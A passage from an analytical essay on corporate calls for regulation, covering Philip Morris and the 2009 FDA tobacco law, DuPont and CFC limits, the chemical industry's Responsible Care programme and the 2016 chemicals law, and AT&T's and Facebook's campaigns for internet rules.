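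The March 2001 poll also found that 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. UCSF quoted Malone as saying that this was a reason for caution about any bill the company could accept. But the respondents were predicting how other people would react, and many may have thought they would not be fooled themselves. The figure does show that when Philip Morris made its proposal, it knew the proposal might reassure smokers.

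### Project Sunrise

Philip Morris had been planning since the mid-1990s to work with some of its opponents against the rest. In 1995 its corporate affairs department began Project Sunrise, a plan to keep both smoking and the company socially acceptable, which was meant to continue until 2006. Staff imagined different futures and gave the bleakest ones names like "Avalanche" and "Blade Runner", according to PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*.

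Part of the plan aimed to split what the company called the "anti-tobacco industry" (ATI). Joshua Slavitt, who worked on policy issues, proposed building relationships with "moderate" groups to "disrupt the ATI's cohesion" and draw attention to "prohibitionists". Youth smoking was the most promising subject. Philip Morris could advertise its partnership with any group that agreed to work on the issue, and ask whether a group that refused really cared about children or just wanted to ban cigarettes. The plan also called for gathering information on the groups' leaders and money, and for reducing their funding.

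The company carried out some of this. In 1998 it offered to pay for an anti-smoking programme at 4-H, a national youth organisation. Its head office accepted, but many state and local clubs refused after tobacco-control groups pressured them.

Critics of the later FDA bill attributed the quarrels it caused among campaigners to Philip Morris's Project Sunrise. The company did follow the plan's method when it negotiated with one health group and not the others. But the project's name disappears from its papers in 2000, and campaigners already disagreed about whether a weak law was better than none. Philip Morris would have benefited from that disagreement even without a plan.

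### The health groups that negotiated

In March 2000 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and four other health groups listed powers they said the FDA should have and challenged Philip Morris to match its words with action. "The critical question is, what does Philip Morris mean by regulation," said Matthew Myers, the Campaign's president. A company merely posing as responsible would refuse what the groups were asking for.

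For three years, Philip Morris's position on regulation disappointed health groups. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign Opposes Philip Morris' Cynical FDA Proposal* argued that the company's plan would change none of its marketing. In 2002 the health groups united behind a bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine, and the Campaign complained that Philip Morris would not endorse it. Talks on another bill collapsed in October 2003. The company said that health groups had insisted at the last minute on giving the FDA power to ban all cigarettes. Myers called this "completely false", and Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry* (2003) blamed the industry's demands for loopholes.

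DeWine quietly restarted the talks. Roll Call reported that intermediaries set up the calls because neither side wanted to telephone the other, and that the Campaign did not tell its closest allies about the talks. Philip Morris dropped its opposition to the FDA's 1996 rule on marketing and sales to young people, and the Campaign accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero. The senators introduced the resulting bill in 2004, and the cancer, heart and lung associations supported it too.

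These groups changed their minds about the company's position but did not come to trust the company. "Philip Morris is the opponent," said William Corr, the Campaign's executive director, who insisted that Philip Morris had shifted and the Campaign had not. When a company executive later boasted of having "partnered" with the health organisations, they sent the company a letter demanding that it stop using the word.

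Researchers disagree about whether the company had changed its position. *Philip Morris' FDA gambit*, an academic comparison, found the 2004 bill compatible with almost all of the company's core principles. McDaniel and Malone noted that many of its provisions differed from those of the bills the company had favoured in 2001. Both can be right, because the principles were general enough to fit a range of laws. The bill protected the principle that mattered most to the company's survival, that the FDA could never abolish cigarettes.

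The 2004 bill failed when House and Senate negotiators dropped it from a larger tax bill. McDaniel and Malone suspected that Philip Morris, with its connections in Congress, had known this would happen and had earned credit for supporting a law it would never have to obey. They had no documents showing this, and the company's later conduct counts against the idea. Its parent company, by then called Altria, announced that it "wholeheartedly" supported the reintroduced bill (Altria, 2005) and was still endorsing the legislation when it passed in 2009.

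### The groups that refused

Some campaigners thought any agreement with Philip Morris was a mistake. Paul Billings of the American Lung Association told Roll Call that there was "just no benefit to working with them", although his organisation backed the bill. PR Watch complained that nobody had invited former Surgeons General, experts on the industry's documents or groups such as Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights to help write the bill.

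*New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory*, a 2005 post on the Tobacco Analysis blog, predicted that FDA regulation would work as a stamp of approval. It also predicted that state legislators would think the problem was solved and stop funding tobacco control. The companies would gain goodwill, and they would escape punishment in court by arguing that they had already submitted to regulation.

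Philip Morris did cite its support for FDA regulation in court, as proof that it had changed, when it defended itself in the Justice Department's racketeering case against the industry. The judge, Gladys Kessler, was therefore an audience for the call, and she had access to an enormous record of the company's conduct. In 2006 she ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had violated the racketeering law and were likely to continue their illegal practices. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009. Congress passed the FDA law three weeks later, so we don't know whether an earlier law would have ended the case, as the blog had feared.

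### Rival manufacturers

The other large cigarette companies opposed the bill, and R.J. Reynolds called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, already had about half of a $40 billion market. Advertising restrictions would make it harder for smaller brands to take customers from Philip Morris, so the bill could raise rivals' costs.

The other tobacco companies' opposition also improved Philip Morris's image, as its advisers had expected. In March 2001 a public relations consultant wrote that their resistance gave Philip Morris "a chance to distinguish itself from its competitors as a good corporate citizen". A company lawyer told a member of Congress that the opposition was "actually a good thing", since it would keep the effort from looking pro-tobacco.

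People who thought of tobacco companies as a single industry would take the rivals' anger as a sign that the bill was tough, while those who noticed the market shares would take it as a sign that the bill favoured Marlboro. After the law passed, R.J. Reynolds and other rivals sued to overturn its limits on marketing, but Philip Morris did not join them.

Philip Morris understood that its support could damage a bill. In 2001 it preferred two Republican bills, one by Frist and one by Representative Tom Davis, but tried to hide this so that it would not seem to be dictating to Congress. Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not back it. Meanwhile its public relations firm appears to have been preparing talking points, an opinion article and letters for Davis to use to promote the bill.

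### Employees

*What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) examined how Philip Morris employees received the company's new emphasis on responsibility, which included support for regulation. In a 1998 survey, employees of the American cigarette business rated statements from 1 to 5. They gave 3.8 to the claim that the company was socially responsible, but only 2.8 to the statement that when senior management, who would be announcing the change, said something, "you can believe it's true". Morale scored 2.3.

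After years of telling employees that the company would fight its critics and win, management began telling them to seek common ground. In 2000 the company also acknowledged that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive. Parrish worried that some would see the change as surrender and others as a phase. A year into the campaign, he told employees that most of them still did not see full "buy in" to its main ideas. When the company tested an advertisement explaining that light cigarettes were no safer than others, one member of an employee focus group asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?"

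Other employees took the new story more seriously than management did. The youth smoking prevention department offered employees $250 for useful ideas and received about 200 between 1999 and 2002. It rewarded three, including a suggestion to sponsor a television documentary on raising resilient children. It rejected a suggestion that Philip Morris publicly support a nationwide minimum smoking age of 21, a call for regulation that would have had a real cost for the company.

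### The public and the advertisements

*Tobacco Companies’ Public Relations Efforts*, a chapter in a National Cancer Institute monograph, is the best review of what tobacco companies' image campaigns achieved. Most of the campaigns were about charity and youth smoking, not the FDA, so they show how far a distrusted company could improve its reputation while also calling for regulation, but not what the call itself contributed.

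Philip Morris's corporate advertising, as distinct from its cigarette advertising, reached $317.5 million in 2000. That year the company spent $142 million on publicising its charitable giving and $125 million on the giving itself. One television commercial, which cost an estimated $1 million, celebrated a donation of macaroni and cheese, worth about $125,000, to refugees from Kosovo.

A market research firm tracked the campaign's results with telephone surveys of about 2,000 adults. Between September 1999 and August 2001, favourable opinions of Philip Morris rose from 26% to 38%, while unfavourable ones barely changed, from 41% to 42%. The share of people with no opinion fell from 33% to 20%, so the campaign had mostly won over these people rather than the company's critics. Among African Americans, one of the groups the campaign was aimed at, favourable opinions rose from 18% to 40%. Among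 opinion leaders, such as voters who ran companies or worked in government, they went from 41% to 38%, a change within the margin of error. People who were aware of the advertisements were more likely to have an unfavourable opinion than those who were not (44% against 37%), possibly because the advertisements reminded some of them why they disliked the company.

These surveys can't separate the effect of the advertisements from that of everything else that happened in those two years, but an experiment by Henriksen and Fortmann could. They showed 218 Californians aged 18 to 27 either four Philip Morris advertisements about youth smoking, four about its community service, or four by the brewer Anheuser-Busch about underage drinking. Both sets of Philip Morris advertisements improved opinions of the company by nearly the same amount. The improvement was largest among people who did not know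 that Philip Morris sold tobacco, who made up between 36% and 43% of the participants. Some confused the company with the light bulb maker Philips.

In a national telephone survey of 12- to 17-year-olds, those who had seen a Philip Morris advertisement were less likely to want cigarette companies to go out of business. The advertisement may not have caused this difference, because teenagers who already liked the companies may have paid more attention to it. But in a randomised trial, Californians aged 14 to 17 who watched tobacco companies' smoking-prevention advertisements became more sympathetic to the industry than those who watched other advertisements.

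Philip Morris also presented its case for regulation to organisations. Over three months, its field teams met representatives of 650 groups, nearly all of them businesses such as shops, wholesalers and restaurants. Only 20% supported the company's position, 3% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or wanted to consult their members. The only health organisation was the Utah Nurses Association. Its representative personally agreed with Philip Morris but thought the association could hardly say so when the American Medical Association wanted stronger regulation.

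### The 2009 Act

In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over tobacco. A month later, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) described the law's strengths and weaknesses in *Compromise or Capitulation?* The law partly met the demands Philip Morris had made in 2000 and 2001.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2000–2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
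|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes | No FDA power to do it | Gave the FDA no such power |
| Nicotine | No FDA power to eliminate it | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required large graphic warnings on front and back |
| Marketing | No FDA limits on marketing to adults | Let the FDA restrict advertising and promotion, and put its 1996 youth rules into effect |
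| State powers | Keep the 1965 federal preemption | Lifted preemption of state marketing rules, but stopped states from setting product standards |

By 2009, Philip Morris was supporting a law with clauses it had once fought. The limits on marketing may have hurt it less than its rivals, but a picture of diseased lungs would put off Marlboro smokers as much as smokers of other brands. Raising rivals' costs therefore does not explain why the company would accept the warnings. A better explanation is that it wanted the law's other benefits enough to put up with the warnings, and expected something harsher if it refused.

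Glantz and colleagues thought Congress could have passed a stronger law. Health groups had negotiated the terms when they expected Republicans to dominate government, and nobody reopened them after the Democrats won in 2008. The Act's ban on flavours exempted menthol, although about 70% of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans contained it. The Act also gave manufacturers and growers three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee on tobacco. Glantz and colleagues argued that even a perfect law would help the market leader by keeping the market as it was.

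The law addressed the worry about a stamp of approval by forbidding companies to suggest to consumers that the FDA had endorsed a product or that regulation had made it less harmful. The head of Altria endorsed the Act but expressed reservations, on free speech grounds, about clauses that restricted what manufacturers could truthfully say. Glantz and colleagues thought the courts might agree with him.

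### Trust and health

Philip Morris's reputation improved from last place in 1999 to 48th in 2004 in an annual ranking of the 60 most visible American companies. In January 2004, 58% of Americans told the company's pollsters that the tobacco industry was acting more responsibly than before, and 41% that Philip Morris was more responsible than other tobacco companies. These results are from years of expensive advertising, before Kessler's ruling and the FDA law, so they are weak evidence of how much the call for regulation helped or whether the gain lasted.

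Fix, O'Connor and colleagues surveyed 678 American smokers between November 2009 and January 2010 for *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* (2011). Only 28% had heard of the new law. When asked whether tobacco companies told the government everything they knew about cigarettes, 19% said yes and 76% said no. About 30% thought the companies were sincere in offering information to help their customers quit. The questions were about the whole industry, so smokers may have had a better opinion of Philip Morris, but the survey provides no evidence that its support for the law had won their trust.

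The survey also gives some evidence on the fear behind the 63% figure. Only 26% of these smokers thought that government rules could make smoking less harmful, and 65% thought they could not. Regulation would suggest to 43% that tobacco was more harmful than they had believed, while 52% said it would not, so a large minority would take regulation as a warning rather than a reassurance. However, 43% believed that the government had evaluated their own brand, the sort of mistake critics had expected.

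None of this shows whether the law improved public health. Glantz and colleagues wrote too early to measure its effect, and a fall in smoking after 2009 would not prove that the law had worked, because smoking had been falling for decades. A company's reputation is a poor guide to whether public health has improved. The National Cancer Institute's chapter found that the industry's youth smoking campaigns had improved opinions of the companies but generally failed to reduce youth smoking. Older teenagers approved of smoking more and were more likely to smoke after seeing the advertisements aimed at parents.

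Supporting one law also did not commit the company to supporting others. According to TobaccoTactics, a tobacco-control research site, Altria contributed $16 million in 2016 to a campaign against higher tobacco taxes in Colorado. Voters rejected the increase.

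## Chemical makers: ozone, Responsible Care and the 2016 chemicals law

In 1998, John Ehrenfeld of MIT told an audience that the chemical industry rated "down there with the tobacco industry" in measures of public opinion, according to MIT News. Chemical makers had already tried two ways of improving their reputation. DuPont had backed international limits on one of its best-known products, and the industry's trade association had adopted a code of conduct that no government enforced. After 2009, the association tried a third, supporting a stronger federal law on toxic chemicals.

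### DuPont's promise

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would rise to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990).

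DuPont also promised, in newspaper advertisements and in testimony to Congress, that it was "prepared to stop production" if reputable evidence showed that some of the compounds endangered health by depleting ozone. Smith (1998), who analysed the ethics of DuPont's strategy, quotes both versions. The promise set no date and named nobody to judge the evidence, so a company that never meant to stop could also have made it. Other DuPont advertisements in 1975 called it irresponsible "to act without the facts" (The Pop History Dig, *Applause for Du Pont?*).

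Smith thinks the promise earned DuPont some credibility and slowed the move towards a ban. But it did little to protect the use of CFCs in spray cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other consumer companies followed. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most aerosol uses, and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. If the promise delayed regulation, it did so for refrigerants, foams and solvents, which the federal government left unregulated.

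When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the limits to those uses, DuPont helped set up a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. It also stopped looking for substitutes, on which it had been spending $3 million to $4 million a year. These actions cast doubt on DuPont's promise to give up the product if necessary, but even a sincere company might have concluded that the danger had passed, because the National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration had no interest in new limits.

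### Support for international limits, 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. That September DuPont said that it "now would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and endorsed a UN protocol to do so. It still saw no immediate danger from existing emissions, and it added that substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years if someone provided the incentives.

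In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit from the switch to substitutes. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would not pay that price unless governments restricted CFCs. Steed also thought that strict American regulation was coming anyway. A treaty would at least bind the European producers, who had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the American ban and taken some of the American companies' world market share.

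DuPont's CFC sales came to about $600 million a year, only 2% of the company's total, so it was risking little of its income. With so little at stake, a self-serving company would have been about as likely to support a treaty as a public-spirited one, so the announcement was weak evidence of DuPont's motives. It was stronger evidence about the product, since the world's largest producer was now conceding that unlimited growth was unsafe.

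By making the concession, DuPont also lost control of the argument. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone diplomacy, told Grist in *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that DuPont and the other American producers had meant something like a freeze. When the American delegation used the opening to press for eliminating CFCs, the producers "screamed bloody murder" and felt they were being punished for a good deed. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required cuts of 50%.

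Smith says instead that DuPont lobbied during these years for a tougher treaty. Her main evidence is a remark at a congressional hearing in July 1990 about what DuPont had announced "not much more than about a year ago", which would put the announcement well after the treaty was signed. Parson's version fits better with what the company's chairman said in early 1988.

### The promise comes due, 1988

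In February 1988 three senators wrote to DuPont, reminding it of its old promise and urging it to stop making CFCs. The chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. Then an international scientific panel, on which McFarland was the only industry member, reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within about a week DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

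DuPont said that it had followed the science, and one of its managers testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. The timing supports the claim about science, since the refusal came before the panel's report and the reversal came after it. But Maxwell and Briscoe found that the vice president for external affairs had urged colleagues to act before another producer did, so that DuPont would get most of the credit. They also argue that the company had made its choice in 1986 and that the new evidence only brought the date forward.

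DuPont got the credit it wanted from people outside the industry. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had wanted deeper cuts than the treaty required, said, "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all." The head of the EPA took the announcement as proof that substitutes were coming. In *Depletion of Ozone Layer*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, Griff Lambert blamed industry for years of lost time but felt obliged to congratulate DuPont. People in the industry were less impressed. An executive at ICI, the British producer, said it had long been clear that these CFCs would disappear. Some of DuPont's customers, who had lobbied alongside it for a decade, worried about who would supply their existing equipment.

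The announcement gave no date for the end of production. In 1991 DuPont fought a shareholder's resolution, backed by Friends of the Earth, that would have committed it to stopping by 1995. In 1995 it was still making CFCs, though it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986 and had stopped in Europe and Canada. Smith considers this a broken promise. DuPont replied that the American government had asked it to continue, and that stopping would have had "no meaningful impact on our financial results". If that is true, DuPont didn't continue for the money, but keeping its promise to give up CFCs would also have cost it little.

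Outsiders could check most of this, because government scientists measured the ozone, the treaty limited production, and anyone could look up the old advertisements. DuPont's 1970s promise was nearly worthless at the time, but it was specific enough for senators to embarrass the company with it fourteen years later.

### Did DuPont have a secret lead?

One popular explanation of the 1986 change is that DuPont had already found substitutes and wanted a treaty that would ruin its European rivals. European producers suspected this at the time. Parson traces the claim in print to a 1993 article, co-written by James Maxwell and based on interviews with ICI executives, who had an obvious reason to believe it. In 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe wrote that DuPont had made only "limited" progress on substitutes before the treaty but was confident it could develop them.

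*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested the claim by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. It compared these with patents on hazardous air pollutants, which had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the treaty, it increased by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or by about 135% using a different statistical method.

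Dugoua found that patenting climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. A company that had been hiding a breakthrough would have hurried to patent it once the treaty created a market, causing a sudden jump. DuPont's spending also fits a gradual climb, since Smith shows that the division's research budget reached the company's normal level only in 1988.

The secret lead is probably a myth, but DuPont could still have had a commercial motive. It had barely started work on substitutes, yet it could expect to beat its competitors. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this business make their money at the beginning and end of a product's life. Limits on CFCs offered DuPont both opportunities, through higher prices for CFCs and an early start in substitutes.

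The regulation then went further than DuPont wanted. In 1990, Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and limited HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics manufacturers, who had bought some of DuPont's most profitable CFCs, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of every chemical company, since most of the public did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the country's chemicals, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash,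 who has studied such programmes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries that people consider dangerous or untrustworthy.

Responsible Care was self-regulation and involved no request to the government. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, safety, transport, customers and neighbours. Every member of the association had to adopt them. But the codes listed areas to work on without setting targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so in theory a company could have complied with a trivial reduction, such as using less office paper.

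Members graded their own progress each year and submitted results signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify them. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but in its first decade it never did. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because American antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. A company therefore risked little by joining, and a careless one could gain as much from the programme's good name as a careful one.

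King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the EPA's annual Toxic Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size, then scored each plant by how far it was from that norm. Suppose a plant emits 130 units when similar plants normally emit 100. If the norm falls to 90 the next year and the plant cuts its emissions to 120, it is cleaner but still 30 units above the norm, so it has made no progress relative to its peers.

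Companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a second analysis, which compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and they warned against concluding that the programme made companies worse. They found no sign in either analysis that it made them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members were responsible for the faster decline after 1990.

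King and Lenox gave some reasons for doubt. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme also covered worker safety and emergency planning, which the emissions data don't measure. It may have helped by directing public pressure towards companies that hadn't joined. Later estimates are less favourable. Between 1988 and 2001, plants owned by members increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to statistically similar plants owned by non-members.

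### "Don't trust us, track us"

The association tested its message before the launch. According to the Environmental Working Group (EWG), an advocacy organisation that has published many of the industry's internal papers, polls and focus groups showed that a "commitment to improve performance" was the strongest claim available. The claim was shrewd because people who distrust a company can believe that it intends to improve without believing that it already performs well.

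The polls partly support this. An internal paper by the Chemical Manufacturers Association describes a survey with 4,400 responses in which the industry's favourability was 28%, next to last among the industries compared. The same respondents overwhelmingly supported the ten principles. After advertisements in early 1990 announced the programme to some 62 million readers, 36% of people in another survey agreed that the industry was heading in the right direction. The association's outreach plan gives no figure from before the advertisements, so the association apparently could not tell whether they had changed anyone's mind.

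The industry used the slogan "Don't trust us, track us" to invite outsiders to check its performance. In 1998 the Public Interest Research Groups (PIRGs), a network of consumer and environmental campaigners, telephoned 187 members' plants with seven basic questions. At 72 of them, the callers could not reach anyone who would answer, according to PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998). The PIRGs were hardly neutral, but the industry had invited this kind of check.

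People who worked with the industry were disappointed for a different reason. Peter Sandman (2002), a risk communication consultant, thought that chemical companies had greatly reduced emissions and improved safety but gained almost nothing in reputation. The public believed that the industry had polished its image and changed little else. King and Lenox's results suggest that both views could be partly right. The industry did become much cleaner, but membership in Responsible Care was a poor guide to which companies had cleaned up.

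Public opinion of the industry was slow to improve in Europe, where it also ran Responsible Care. Process Engineering's *Chemical reputation improves* (2004) reported the first overall improvement since the industry's annual survey began in 1992, with 48% of 9,000 respondents positive and 44% negative. The survey can't isolate the effect of Responsible Care because it had no comparison country without the programme. Experiments on voluntary programmes, covered in a later section, can isolate such effects.

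The programme's Public Advisory Panel, a group of outsiders invited by the industry, pressed for external evaluation and eventually got it. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports third-party checks at nearly 1,200 facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) also lists a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a matching figure for non-members, readers can't tell whether members did better, which is the problem King and Lenox set out to correct.

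### The 2016 chemicals law

The industry had already helped write one law on toxic chemicals. In 1976 DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, told Heckert, then a senior vice president, to work with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the Toxic Substances Control Act. Shapiro later said the result was "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply fought it.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed some 62,000 chemicals already on the market to stay there without review. To restrict one, the EPA had to prove that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban because the EPA had not met that standard, and the agency largely stopped trying to impose such restrictions. In four decades it restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the act, including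 CFCs in aerosols.

In 2009 the American Chemistry Council published principles for modernising the law and began to call for reform. Its members could benefit from a stronger law, although the call looked like arguing against interest because the old law barely restricted them. The old law was so weak that others had stepped in. States were passing their own restrictions, big retailers were refusing to stock products with certain ingredients, and since 2007 the European Union had required companies to supply safety data on chemicals they sold there. A credible federal regulator could reassure customers, and a federal law could stop states from adding restrictions of their own.

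The main fight was over federal preemption of state chemical laws. In May 2013, shortly before his death, Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat who had spent years proposing much tougher bills without Republican support, agreed on a compromise with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican. California officials warned that it could disable their state's chemical laws. Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over the negotiations and introduced a revised bill with Vitter in March 2015. Several state attorneys general still objected, as did Senator Barbara Boxer of California, who supported a rival bill that left states free to set stricter rules.

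Days after Udall and Vitter introduced their bill, Hearst Newspapers reported that the properties of a Word file of a draft circulating in the Senate listed the American Chemistry Council as its source. Boxer cited this at the bill's hearing as a sign that the regulated industry was writing its own regulation. The Council answered that the listing did not show who had written the text. Udall's office said the draft was its own and it had sent copies to many interested groups, one of which had probably saved the file and returned it.

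That explanation is plausible, because the label records whose software saved the file, not who chose the words. The label does show that the Council had a copy to edit, which is routine in lobbying and which nobody really denied. People who already distrusted the industry treated the file as proof of capture. Comparing the text with the old law and with what the Council had asked for was a better test, and anyone could do it.

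Environmental groups disagreed about the bill, much as health groups had over Philip Morris. The Environmental Defense Fund backed the Senate bill early and negotiated for improvements. It reasoned that the existing law protected nobody, that most states would never regulate chemicals, and that a bill without industry support would not pass. The Environmental Working Group opposed the bill to the end. It thought the safety standard was too weak, the pace too slow and the loss of state powers too great. Neither group's position depended on trusting the Council. They disagreed mostly about whether the EPA would use its new powers, and so whether the states could safely give up some of theirs.

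President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act in June 2016, after the House passed it 403 to 12. The law removed the "least burdensome" requirement and required the EPA to judge a chemical's safety without regard to cost. The agency had to review chemicals already in use and reach a finding on each new one before it went on sale. The law also set deadlines, so outsiders could see when the agency fell behind. But it required only 20 high-priority reviews to be under way at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 chemicals would take 150 years.

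The Council got part of the preemption it wanted. States kept the restrictions they adopted before 22 April 2016, and California kept its warning label system. But for most chemicals under high-priority review, states generally can't impose new restrictions while the EPA is deciding. The EPA's final decision overrides new state rules on the same uses, even if it finds the chemical safe. A state can apply for a waiver.

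In March 2024 the EPA used the 2016 law to ban chrysotile asbestos, the only kind still imported into the United States. The Council had opposed the ban on behalf of chlorine producers, some of whom still used asbestos in their plants.

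## AT&T and Facebook advertise for internet rules, 2018–2021

Philip Morris made its case for regulation mainly to politicians and businesses, but AT&T and Facebook advertised theirs to the public. AT&T ran newspaper ads in January 2018, and by 2021 Facebook was advertising on television, in podcasts and on the screen of a supermarket's key-copying machine.

### AT&T's "Internet Bill of Rights"

In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to repeal its 2015 net neutrality rules, which banned internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down, or delivering them faster for a fee ("paid prioritization"). According to Next TV's *AT&T's Stephenson*, the FCC said that the Federal Trade Commission could police unfair conduct without the rules. AT&T had supported the repeal, as E-Commerce Times' *AT&T Raises Eyebrows With Call for Internet Bill of Rights* noted.

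Six weeks after the vote, AT&T bought full-page newspaper advertisements, much as it had advertised for a single telephone system under Theodore Vail. The advertisements carried an open letter in which its chief executive, Randall Stephenson, asked Congress for an "Internet Bill of Rights" that would guarantee neutrality, openness and privacy. He wanted it to apply to "all internet companies" (CircleID, *AT&T CEO Publishes Open Letter Calling for Internet Bill of Rights*, 2018), which would have included Google and Facebook as well as the companies that sell connections.

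The federal rules were already gone, so the new law would mostly have replaced rules that others were trying to write. Montana had barred providers with state contracts from blocking sites or charging for faster speeds. Morris (2018), in *Why AT&T Says Congress Should Pass a Net Neutrality Law*, called differing state rules a "nightmare scenario" for big providers and part of the reason for the advertisements. In the Senate, every Democrat and one Republican backed a resolution to restore the 2015 rules. A new national law could have overridden orders like Montana's and made the resolution look unnecessary.

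Stephenson wrote in his letter that AT&T did not block websites, slow them down or degrade service because of their content. Sumagaysay (2018), in *AT&T ad campaign calls for 'net neutrality' law*, pointed out that he did not mention paid prioritization. A law that matched the letter would have required only what AT&T said it already did, while still allowing it to sell fast lanes. The letter's examples of future needs, self-driving cars and remote surgery, are the kind of traffic a provider might want to charge extra to carry.

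The campaign group Free Press was scathing about the letter. Its *AT&T's Net Neutrality Ad Isn't Fooling Anyone* (2018) said that AT&T had spent nearly $17 million on lobbyists in 2017 to support the repeal, though that is probably the company's total lobbying spending, which would have covered many other subjects. The group's better argument was that one rule for internet providers and websites makes little sense, because providers carry other people's material while websites produce or select it. USTelecom, the broadband providers' trade association, praised AT&T's "ironclad commitment" to an open internet in its *Statement*. Both groups had taken sides long before the letter, so their reactions are weak evidence of how it affected people who were undecided.

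AT&T had a legitimate complaint. The 2015 rules had lasted less than three years, and a later FCC could bring them back. A company planning networks that take years to build can reasonably want Congress to settle the rules, even if it dislikes the 2015 ones. The letter would have been better evidence of good faith if AT&T had said in it whether it would accept a ban on paid prioritization.

### Zuckerberg's four areas

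Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for regulation in the Washington Post in March 2019, after two years of scandals over Russian interference and the misuse of users' data. In *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, Zuckerberg (2019) asked for rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (the ability to move your data from one service to another). He also wrote that he agreed with the lawmakers who often told him Facebook had too much power over speech.

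The Markup's *What Does Facebook Mean When It Says It Supports “Internet Regulations”?* (2021) compared Facebook's requests over the next two years with its existing practices and found that most would have changed little at the company. Facebook's 2021 fact sheet, *The Internet Needs New Rules*, gives some of the details.

| Area | What Facebook asked for | What it already did | What it resisted or left out |
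|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Required systems for removing it, and regular public figures | Ran such systems and published figures | Liability for single posts that slip through; short deadlines for removal |
| Elections | Standards for political advertisers, and the Honest Ads Act | Checked advertisers' identities and kept a public archive | Had reportedly lobbied against the Honest Ads Act |
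| Privacy | A national law resembling the EU's | Had to obey the EU's law in Europe | Differing state laws; the fact sheet wanted the law to recognise the value of personalised advertising |
| Data portability | Rules on what people can move and who protects it | Let users move photos and posts | Did not let users move their lists of friends |

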